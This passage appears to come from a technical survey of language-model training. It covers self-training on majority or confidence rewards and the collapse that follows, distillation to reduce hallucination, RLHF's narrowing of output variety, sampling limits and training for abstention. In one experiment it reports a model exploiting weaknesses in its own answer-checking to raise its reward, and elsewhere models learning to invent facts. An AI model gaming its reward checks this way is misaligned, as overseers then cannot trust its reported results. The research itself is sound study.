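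If the reward is instead the logarithm of the reply's starting probability, then exp(r/β) is p(y)^{1/β}, and

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; p(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Each further round recomputes the reward from the new model and squares the probabilities again, so after three rounds in total the first answer has a probability of 0.98. The answers stay in their starting order throughout.

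A temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but it does so for each token, while this reward does so for whole replies. In the earlier example of the illustrator, a temperature of 0.5 at every token lowers Ingrid Holm's probability from 40 to 31 percent, because it makes the shared first name "Karl" more likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole names raises it to 57 percent. Training can therefore find a likely answer that greedy decoding misses.

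Small changes to the reward can have large side effects. One version divides the log probability by the number of tokens, which makes the exponent 1 + 1/(β|y|) for a reply of |y| tokens. A reply of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of 0.35, and a reply of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total of 0.006. The averaged reward is still higher for the longer reply, because each of its tokens is more probable. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on averaged rewards of this kind padded their replies with repeated text, while models trained on the undivided probability wrote answers that were too short.

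Huang and colleagues point out that none of this adds information to the model, so any improvement in performance needs an explanation. They start by observing that language models are often better at judging replies than at producing them. A model that scores its own replies can therefore use extra computation to find an answer it would seldom reach in a single attempt. They call the resulting change in the distribution of replies "sharpening".

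Huang and colleagues prove results for two ways of training a model on such scores. Fine-tuning the model on its own best-scoring replies does as well in the worst case as any other method, provided that the starting model gives good replies enough probability for sampling to find them. Reinforcement learning can avoid that condition by exploring new replies as the model changes. In both cases the scores come from the model itself, and the theory does not guarantee that a high-scoring reply is true.

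### Gains without an answer key

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be confident and measured whether they also became more accurate. The reward was the negative entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the reply.

They tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA, the competition problems in MATH500, and two American school contests, AMC and the harder AIME. A model can lose points for using the wrong format, so as a control they also trained each model with a reward that depended only on whether the reply had the required format. The table shows each model's average score over the five tests.

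| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.3% | 37.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.7% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |

The confidence reward raised scores by 5.7 points on average, and the format reward alone raised them by 2.8, so a model could get about half of the gain by learning where to put its answer. The confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test. The largest gain over the format reward was on AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.0 percent before training, 15.6 percent with the format reward and 27.0 percent with the confidence reward. AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 11 to 27 percent is about five more correct answers.

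For four of the five tests, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested models on the same questions, without using the answers in training. This approach suits a developer who wants better answers to a fixed list of questions, but it provides little evidence about performance on new ones. The fifth test, GSM8K, had separate questions for training and testing. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 38.1 to 49.2 percent, while none of the other five models gained more than 1.1 points. Four of those five already scored at least 85 percent, which left them less room to improve.

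They also compared different rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 57.7 percent with the entropy reward, 55.9 with the majority reward and 52.8 with rewards of 0 or 1 assigned at random. The random rewards carried no information about the replies, yet the model still gained 2.6 points, the same as with the format reward. To show that it improves this model, a label-free method therefore needs to beat the random-reward score as well as the score before training.

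### Accuracy rises, then falls

Longer training on more questions can reverse these gains. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 maths problems. One run used the majority reward, with eight replies per problem, and another used rewards based on the correct answers. On three sets of contest problems, the majority run at first did at least as well as the correct-answer run. Its test scores then fell while its reward kept rising, and its rewards matched those based on the correct answers less and less often.

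They repeated this with five label-free rewards and varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of replies and the penalty for leaving the starting model. Nearly every setting ended in decline. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems. The decline was slowest when the reward was either agreement or how far each token's distribution was from uniform.

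To see what happened to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, this time rewarding the average log probability of each reply. For 22 problems, training didn't change whether the answer from greedy decoding was correct, but it made the model more confident in that answer. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two problems that improved, the reply with the highest reward was usually correct even though greedy decoding gave a wrong answer before training, as in the case of Ingrid Holm. Sharpening can correct this kind of error, but it seldom did in this test.

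The method's success therefore depends on how well the model's early confidence matches correctness, which varies between models. Under the majority reward, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a version of the Qwen model with extra training on reasoning still had more than 80 percent of its rewards right at the end. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a measurement, counting the steps until fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are right. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted larger gains from ordinary training with an answer key. They present this as a test that needs no labels, although checking whether the rewards are right requires the answers.

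Sharpening each question separately cannot explain the whole collapse. If every question kept its first majority answer, accuracy would settle at the modal ceiling, the share of questions whose majority answer is right, instead of falling to nearly zero. The theorem that He and colleagues prove assumes that the majority answer never changes, and this held when they trained on one problem at a time. With thousands of problems, an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. A model that answered "0" to every problem would earn the full majority reward, so the reward does not prevent the model from drifting toward this.

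Zhang et al., cited by He et al., attribute the early gains to learning the right output format and the later losses to suppressing the uncertain linking words that support reasoning. The first part is consistent with the format control, which accounted for about half of the gain from the confidence reward. He et al. object to the second part, arguing that a loss of entropy alone cannot predict when training will fail, because the models that started with the highest entropy collapsed soonest.

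Whether the model collapses also depends on the amount of training data. In runs of 600 steps, the majority reward caused no collapse with 32 or 128 problems but did with 512 or more. By the end, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the starting model as the one trained on 32. He and colleagues suspect that a small set lets the network memorise a few answers without changing how it handles other problems. This could explain why Prabhudesai and colleagues did not report a collapse on AMC and AIME, which had 83 and 30 problems. Their GSM8K training set had over 7,000 problems, so that result would need another explanation, such as easier problems or a shorter run.

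Training on wrong majority answers did no visible harm when the set was small enough. He and colleagues trained a model on its majority answers to 32 problems, chosen because those answers were nearly always wrong, and its scores on AMC and AIME still improved. They also trained on one problem at a time, using six whose best-rewarded replies were mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the same two problems had improved in the earlier test of 25 and the model was already close to solving them. Qwen2.5-7B also improved with the random rewards, which carried no information, so its gains did not depend on the content of the labels either.

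### Removing the wrong labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same large set of maths problems in three ways. One run used the right answers and another used majority answers. The third also used majority answers, but gave a weight of zero to any problem whose majority answer was wrong.

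The ordinary majority run improved and then deteriorated quickly, while the run without the wrong majorities stayed stable. In the ordinary run, the majority answers were already getting less accurate before performance dropped sharply, which suggests a loop in which wrong labels make the model worse and the worse model produces more wrong labels. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Phi-4-mini, a model from a different family, and on logic puzzles.

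This is good evidence about the cause, but a developer without an answer key could not use the method, because they would need the right answers to know which majorities to drop. Wrong labels may also not be the only problem. In a deliberately extreme run, He and colleagues took one vote on each of 1,024 problems and kept those labels for all 1,024 updates. The labels could not get worse, but the model's scores on three contests still fell to zero.

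A developer who can afford some right answers has to decide which ones to buy. Wang and colleagues measure the damage that a wrong majority does by the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the right answer (A) and the other from the majority answer (Â):

$$s = \lVert A - \hat{A} \rVert_2$$

In the example where five of ten replies gave 1843 and three gave 1847, s is 5.75. If none of the ten replies had been right, an answer key would have given every reply an advantage of zero, and s would be 3.16. By this measure, a wrong majority does more damage when the right answer is among the samples, because training then makes that answer less likely.

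Computing s also requires the right answer, so they trained small classifiers to estimate s from features such as the spread of answers, the length of the replies and the network's internal activity. They used the estimates to choose which 20 percent of the problems to label with right answers. For the other problems, they kept the majority answers that seemed reliable and dropped the rest. The table shows the average score of the largest Qwen3 model on six sets of maths problems.

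| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.4% |
| Majority answers | 36.5% |
| Right answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 35.5% |
| Right answers for a selected 20%, reliable majority answers, the rest dropped | 43.6% |
| Right answers for every problem | 44.6% |

Adding right answers to randomly chosen problems did not help, presumably because the majority answers to many of the remaining problems were still wrong. In a further comparison, models trained only on the problems with added right answers did better than models that also trained on majority answers for the rest.

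Another remedy is to reward answers that pass a check. He and colleagues trained two small models on puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After writing a solution, the model had to judge whether the expression equalled the target, which is much easier than finding it. Around step 200, the model began to exploit weaknesses in its own checking, but the rewards then became more accurate again and the true score kept rising. The model can check its own arithmetic because the expression contains everything needed, whereas a birth year has to be looked up.

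### Softer targets in summarisation

The opposite change to training has also reduced some errors. Ordinary fine-tuning treats each next token in an example text as the only right one, giving it a target of 1 and every other token a target of 0. If the example continues "The student did well in" with "physics", then "maths" gets the same target of 0 as an unrelated word. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that these hard labels make models overconfident and so contribute to hallucination.

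Their alternative is knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The training loss is the ordinary one plus α times a loss for differing from the teacher. This is equivalent to training on a single softened target,

$$\text{target} = \frac{\text{hard label} + \alpha \times \text{teacher's probabilities}}{1 + \alpha}$$

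If the teacher gives "physics" a probability of 0.4 and "maths" 0.3, the targets are 0.70 and 0.15 when α = 1, and 0.45 and 0.27 when α = 10.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then had them summarise news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM collections. A separate model judged whether the article supported each summary. The table compares hard labels with the largest α the researchers tried for each student.

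| Student | CNN/Daily Mail, hard labels | CNN/Daily Mail, softened | XSUM, hard labels | XSUM, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 86.3% | 87.7% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 77.6% |

The softened targets did better in all six comparisons, but the gains range from 0.2 to 2.4 points and several are no larger than the variation between training runs. A second measure, which estimates faithfulness from how much the network attends to the article, improved in three cases and got worse in the other three.

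Their own example shows how hard such judgements are. An article reports that the rugby player Josh Strauss is joining Sale Sharks. The model trained on hard labels left this out and wrote a history of the club. The model trained on softened targets summarised the article, which is clearly better, but it added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract". Nguyen and colleagues count this as a refinement, although the article text they print does not give the length of the contract.

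These results are compatible with the gains from sharpening because they concern different errors. Prabhudesai and colleagues counted wrong final answers to problems that mostly have one right answer. Nguyen and colleagues counted claims in summaries that the source article did not support. They did not test whether softer targets reduce false statements from memory. Many different sentences can be valid in a summary, so a hard label penalises acceptable wordings along with errors. The majority reward avoids this problem because it compares only final answers.

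A model trained on its own majority answers also gets no outside information, whereas the student in these tests learned from a teacher roughly two to nine times its size. The improvement could therefore come from the teacher's better knowledge of which words fit the article and not from the soft targets. Researchers could separate these explanations by using a teacher of the same size and training as the student, or by softening the labels without a teacher.

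## How preference training reduces the variety of answers

The training that turns a language model into a chatbot narrows its answers as a side effect, whereas training a model on its own majority answers does so deliberately. Chatbot training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies to instructions. Preference training follows, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers often call a model "aligned" after these two stages and a "base model" if it has only had pretraining.

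### From a slight preference to a single answer

In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply. In the usual design, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first reply to the second. Suppose a base model is equally likely to suggest "Luna" and "Biscuit" as a cat's name, and 60 percent of raters prefer Luna. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

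As in self-training, the best trained model multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Luna therefore becomes 1.5^{1/β} times as likely as Biscuit. If β is 1, the model suggests Luna 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. If β is 0.1, it suggests Luna 98 percent of the time, although four in ten raters prefer Biscuit. The reward scores each reply separately and has no term for variety across replies.

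Raters' tastes can narrow the answers further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who introduced the Verbalized Sampling prompting method in 2025, found that raters consistently prefer familiar, conventional text to equally valid but less typical text. Earlier researchers attributed the loss of variety to poor reward models or to training algorithms that favour the majority. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a perfect reward model and algorithm would reduce variety, because the bias is already in the raters' judgements.

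A simple model of this bias uses the base model's probability, p(y), as a measure of how familiar a reply is. Let the reward be the reply's quality, u(y), plus α ln p(y), where α is the strength of the bias. The trained model is then

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; p(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

When replies are equally good, the quality term cancels out and training only sharpens the base model's probabilities. Suppose a base model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, training raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving about 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003.

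A bias that most people share could also explain why different companies' models give the same answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three told the same one. Overlapping training text could have the same effect, so the example does not establish the cause.

### The effective number of next steps

The branching factor measures how many plausible ways a model has of continuing at each step. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on a journal paper by Yang and colleagues, defines it as the exponential of the entropy per token:

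$$\text{BF} = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

Here H is the entropy, in nats, of the model's distribution over replies of N tokens to the prompt x. A branching factor of 12 means that the model's output is as unpredictable as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens at every step. Over ten tokens, that is equivalent to a choice among about 62 billion equally likely texts, compared with about six for a branching factor of 1.2.

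The researchers compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and added OLMo-2 and a small Qwen3 model to check the results. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions, writing stories and news articles, and continuing random strings. An early summary, *Investigating LLM Probability Concentration via Branching Factor (BF)*, reported that alignment reduced the branching factor nearly tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2. The revised abstract gives a smaller overall reduction, by a factor of two to five, and limits the drop from 12 to 1.2 to the early part of a reply. The effect was smallest in OLMo-2.

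The gap in variety between base and aligned models can be much smaller at the settings people use for tests. On science and maths questions, at a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling of 0.9, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version. Lowering the temperature reduces variety in both models, but more in the base model because it starts with more.

Aligned models' scores also changed less when the researchers loosened these settings. Raising the temperature to 1 and removing the nucleus cutoff lowered the base 70B model's score from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, but the aligned model's only from 78.5 to 75.9. Alignment helped smaller models less. The score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.0 to 50.5 percent, a drop of about a fifth.

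Some of the narrowing happens without alignment. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor tends to fall as a reply gets longer, even when the text is a random string. To find out why, the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own words. Continuing its own text therefore makes a model more predictable. Alignment lowers the branching factor at the start of a reply and makes the early fall steeper.

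The researchers also measured the branching factor of models writing stories to find out which stage of training matters most. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning lowered it by 42.3 percent and preference training by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for instruction tuning. In another set of models, instruction tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and each of two methods of preference training then lowered it to 2.17. A third method, which kept collecting judgements on the model's latest replies, avoided part of the loss. The training recipes differed between models, so these figures do not give a general ranking of the stages.

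A few opening words may account for much of the loss of variety. The researchers suspected that alignment steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already produce. They let the base Llama-3-70B write, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early in the reply, and they substantially lowered the base model's branching factor.

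### A favourite random number

Researchers noticed the loss of variety before they knew which training caused it. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from 2022, popularised the term "mode collapse" for this loss in language models. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which was trained further to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave a range of replies, while text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no single answer. It gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99 percent.

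When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The other model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of 10 to 70 percent. Raters had little apparent reason to reward a particular number, so the training seems to have narrowed answers it was never meant to affect.

The post also described "attractors", which are endings that the model returns to even after someone changes the text. The author replaced part of a reply about bugs with the claim that people naively mistake shadows for substance, then let the model continue. The model still produced the same final sentence, word for word. Sampling from the base model at a low temperature did not produce such attractors.

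The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained that model to imitate human-written examples and highly rated model replies, and used RLHF for its successor, davinci-003.

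That correction does not rule out some influence from RLHF. Jan Leike told a commenter on the update that the highly rated replies came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their tendencies from the replies. The author also still held that RLHF can cause mode collapse, citing an anecdote from Paul Christiano about his time at OpenAI. A model there was trained too long on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up describing a wedding party.

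The later measurements on OLMo-2 and similar models support the correction, since instruction tuning alone lowered the branching factor in all of them. But training on example replies written by an earlier model can also pass on that model's narrow range of answers, so the effect of each training stage is hard to judge without knowing who or what wrote the examples.

### Favourable reviews and better code

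Narrower answers can be better or worse depending on the task. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines "generative monoculture" as a model's answers varying less than the human-written texts it probably learned from. Wu and colleagues chose 742 books with ten reviews each from the website Goodreads and had models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier marked every review as positive or negative. The table gives the share of books whose reviews averaged above 0.95 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), which with ten reviews means that all ten were positive.

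| Who wrote the reviews | Training | Books with almost uniformly positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads users | – | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-13b | Pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna-13b | Instruction tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | Preference training | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | Preference training | 100% |

Someone who asked GPT-4 about a controversial book would therefore have got praise every time. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces variety the most. The first Llama model differs greatly from the two that developers built from it, which is good evidence that later training affects variety. The comparison between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat is weaker evidence, because different teams trained them on different data.

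For code, the same kind of narrowing came with better solutions. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 100 easy problems from programming contests. The models' solutions were correct more than twice as often as people's, ran faster and used less memory. But a plagiarism detector found a great deal of similarity between solutions to the same problem from the same model, and none between human solutions. Wu and colleagues warn that programmers who rely on such models could introduce the same security flaws into many different products.

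These comparisons are between many people and one model, and ten reviews by one person would also vary less than ten by different people. To address this, Wu and colleagues asked the models to write as particular people. The share of books with almost uniformly positive reviews fell from 82.1 to 58.1 percent for Llama-2-chat, still far above the human figure, and only from 100 to 97.6 percent for GPT-4. The code experiment does not show that preference training caused the similarity, because it included no base models. Wu and colleagues left them out because the open models they considered could not solve the problems.

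### Several answers merged into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of variety is harmless. In their example, someone asks what medicine to take for a cold. One reply from a base model recommends painkillers, another recommends rest and fluids, a third warns against antibiotics, and a fourth is a block of computer data. The aligned model gives much the same reply each time it is asked, but the user loses little because that reply covers the useful points and leaves out only the data.

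One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about disputed topics and 50 other open-ended questions. On the disputed topics, the average overlap in vocabulary between two replies to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. The chat model's replies were also about 11 times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model.

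Lake and colleagues then looked for information that appeared in the base model's replies but not in the chat model's. On the 50 open-ended questions, the base replies with the most information missing from the chat model's replies tended to be the least helpful. On the disputed topics, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this shift, from variety across replies to variety within a single reply, as a loss of "distributional pluralism" and a gain in "Overton pluralism".

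This explanation works for requests for advice, where a long reply can include several answers. It cannot explain why a model asked for a random number picks one number more often than others, or why the one-word answers that Parikh collected repeat, because each of those replies contains only one answer.

The idea that training merges different views also fits the book reviews poorly. If training had merged the views of ten readers, each review should have contained both praise and criticism, and the classifier should have marked at least some as negative, but it marked nearly all of GPT-4's as positive. Some merging may have gone unnoticed, because a classifier with only two labels cannot distinguish pure praise from a balanced review with a favourable verdict, but merging does not readily explain why so few verdicts were negative.

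Removing poor answers explains only part of the loss of variety in code. When Wu and colleagues compared only correct solutions, the models' solutions were still more alike than people's. Losing some correct methods may not matter to someone who needs one working program, but it matters if many programs then share a flaw.

The branching factor cannot settle the dispute because, like entropy over exact wordings, it counts paraphrases as different answers. It is also close to 1 for a model that gives one answer 99 percent of the time and a completely different one the rest of the time. The early drop from 12 to 1.2 could therefore reflect less varied openings more than less varied ideas.

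The weakest part of Lake and colleagues' argument is its use of GPT-4 to judge helpfulness. GPT-4 also went through preference training, so it may rate replies as helpful partly because they resemble the ones such training produces. In that case, the test would count unusual but useful information as unhelpful. Lake and colleagues checked a small number of the ratings and generally agreed with them. A larger check by people with different views would be more convincing, especially for disputed topics.

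Whether a model merges answers or drops them also affects whether users can see its uncertainty about a fact. Suppose a model assigns similar probabilities to 1843 and 1847 as the year of Velde's birth. A merged reply would be "1843 or 1847", which tells the user that the year is uncertain. If training has instead concentrated the probability on 1843, the model gives only that year, with no sign of doubt.

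### Why a wider sample lets in errors

Raising the temperature is not an easy way to recover the missing answers, even if they are still somewhere in the output distribution. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that, on the question about bugs, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon turned into nonsense. In a test by Wu and colleagues, 99.8 percent of Llama-2-chat's book reviews passed a check for coherent text at a temperature of 1 without truncation, but only 51 percent passed at 1.5. The check rejected text that was too unpredictable, so it may also have removed some unusual but sensible reviews.

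*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to two properties of the output distribution. One is its shape, with a few very likely tokens and a long tail of unlikely ones. Suppose that at some step a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its most likely token, 0.005 to each of nine other valid tokens, and 0.00001 to each of 5,500 invalid tokens. The table shows what happens as the temperature rises.

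| Temperature | Favourite | Nine other valid tokens | Invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.2 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 7% | 68% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 92% |

Each invalid token remains unlikely, but there are so many that they receive most of the probability that the most likely token loses. The nine valid alternatives together receive at most about 8 percent at any temperature.

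Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define validity as the probability that a reply is valid. Diversity is the effective number of valid replies, divided by the number that exist:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

where H is the entropy of the valid replies and V is the set of all of them. The proof assumes that valid tokens always rank above invalid ones and that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If a reply has m positions with more than one valid token, and its validity is at least 1 − ε, then

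$$\text{Div} \;\le\; e^{-m\,c(\epsilon)}$$

where c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. In that limit, each such position halves the largest possible diversity, and ten of them reduce it to about 0.1 percent. Real distributions do not follow this exact shape, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues use it because it makes the proof easier.

Truncation works only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. In the example with nine valid alternatives they do, so keeping the ten most likely tokens would remove every invalid one, and a higher temperature could then spread the probability among the valid ones. The second property Banayeeanzade and colleagues identify is that valid tokens often rank below invalid ones.

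To test the ranking, they stopped a model partway through a text, added a candidate next token and completed the text with greedy decoding. The token counted as valid if another language model judged the finished text good enough. When they did this for one step of a story by a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so a strict cutoff excluded many valid tokens and a loose one admitted many invalid ones. The problem got worse over two and three steps, even when they chose the best possible cutoff at each step. Larger models did only slightly better.

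Small losses at each step compound over a long reply. If a cutoff removes 20 percent of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the valid replies remain possible.

Another filter used the validity labels directly for the first two tokens, then let the model continue normally. At a validity of at least 0.8, the average difference in meaning between replies was 0.40 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.33 for top-k sampling, the best ordinary method, and 0.25 for sampling without truncation. The results varied a lot between tests, but their direction suggests that the model still contains good alternatives that its probabilities do not separate from bad ones.

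Valid tokens sometimes rank above all the invalid ones instead of being mixed with them in the tail of the distribution. This happened when Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. A cutoff that kept exactly the right number of tokens at each step recovered all the states without errors. Ordinary cutoffs failed because they did not match where the valid tokens ended. When the task was to name a random number, even keeping the right number of tokens did not easily recover full variety.

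The study covers 14 models but leaves open how much of the loss of variety comes from pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training. It does explain why changing the sampling settings is a poor remedy, whichever stage caused the loss. The problem persists in recent models. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

### Asking for several answers at once

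Verbalized Sampling avoids the tail of the distribution by changing the prompt. For example, the user asks for several jokes about coffee in one reply, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke several times. The earlier jokes are part of the model's input when it writes each new one, so it can avoid repeating them. Software can then pick one joke from the list, using the stated probabilities if the user wants. Zhang and colleagues report that this increases variety and avoids mode collapse without further training.

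For a joke, a less typical answer is often as good as the usual one. For a factual question, the effect on accuracy depends on how software picks an answer from the list. If the model is calibrated and states its probabilities correctly, picking in proportion to them will be right as often as ordinary sampling. Always picking the likeliest answer will usually be right more often, but it removes the variety.

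Showing the user the whole list avoids that choice. The user can take the most likely answer and still see the probability the model gives it. This helps only if the written probabilities are reliable, and a model can write "40 percent" even if its token probabilities give that answer a different probability. Asking for several answers can also produce errors. If a user asks for five different years in which Velde might have been born, at least four must be wrong.

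## Getting a model to say it does not know

Abstention replaces many uncertain guesses with one safe reply, the reverse of listing several possible answers. Suppose the model that gives five different years for Velde's birth, each 20 percent of the time, switches to always answering "I don't know". The entropy of its answers falls from 1.61 nats to zero, just as it would if the model always answered "1843". But users learn that the model is in doubt only if it answers "I don't know".

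Switching to "I don't know" removes the 80 percent of replies that were wrong, but also the 20 percent that were right. The switch is worthwhile only if the model abstains mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and ordinary training rarely teaches that.

### How example answers can teach guessing

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, retells an argument from a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. Suppose instruction tuning includes the question about Velde's birth with the answer "1847". If the model already has that fact stored, training links the question to it, and the model learns to answer similar questions from stored facts. If the model lacks the fact, training still makes "1847" more likely. The model may memorise only this one answer, which does little harm. But developers want it to generalise to new questions, and in this case it would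 learn to give an exact year without having one stored. The people writing the examples cannot avoid this, because nobody knows which facts the model has.

Training a model on another chatbot's answers has the same flaw. Goldberg points out that when ChatGPT's replies contain facts the model lacks, the model learns to make facts up. It may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

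In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and made-up ones usually get low scores, so Goldberg concludes that factual questions require this kind of training. One reader of the post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, models trained only on examples hallucinated less than models that had also gone through RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. A third doubted that the argument holds when training adjusts the whole network, since the network could then store the new facts.

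Later experiments support Schulman's worry about examples, but not the idea that reinforcement learning is enough to fix the problem. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways and tested each version on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the averages when the model had no documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
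|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Example answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Example answers, with "I don't know" where the model always failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, with errors and abstentions scored alike | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with errors scored below abstentions | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training on example answers raised the error rate by 22 points. About 15 of those points came from the model no longer abstaining on any question, and the other 7 came from questions it had previously answered correctly. When the prompt included retrieved documents, training on examples raised accuracy from 37.7 to 41.1 percent, but errors also rose, from 54.1 to 58.9 percent. Models trained with reinforcement learning also stopped abstaining when "I don't know" scored no better than a wrong answer. The score for abstaining therefore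 matters more than the choice between examples and reinforcement learning.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and an error nothing. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then answering earns

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

on average, and abstaining earns t. The model should answer when p is greater than t.

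A penalty for errors leads to the same rule. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, answering is worthwhile when p − L(1 − p) is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Kalai and colleagues argue that the right threshold depends on the situation, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

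An example with 100 questions, split into five groups of 20, shows what the threshold does. A calibrated model gives its best answer to each question a probability of 0.95 in the first group, 0.8 in the second, 0.6 in the third, 0.3 in the fourth and 0.05 in the fifth.

| Threshold t | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 47 | 13 | 40 |
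| 0.75 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 60 |

Raising the threshold t from 0 to 0.5 removes 33 errors and 7 correct answers. Raising it to 0.75 removes only 8 more errors along with 12 more correct answers, because the answers it withholds were right 60 percent of the time. The second increase makes sense only if an error is much worse than a missing answer. The rule also depends on the model being well calibrated. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 60 percent of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 when it should abstain.

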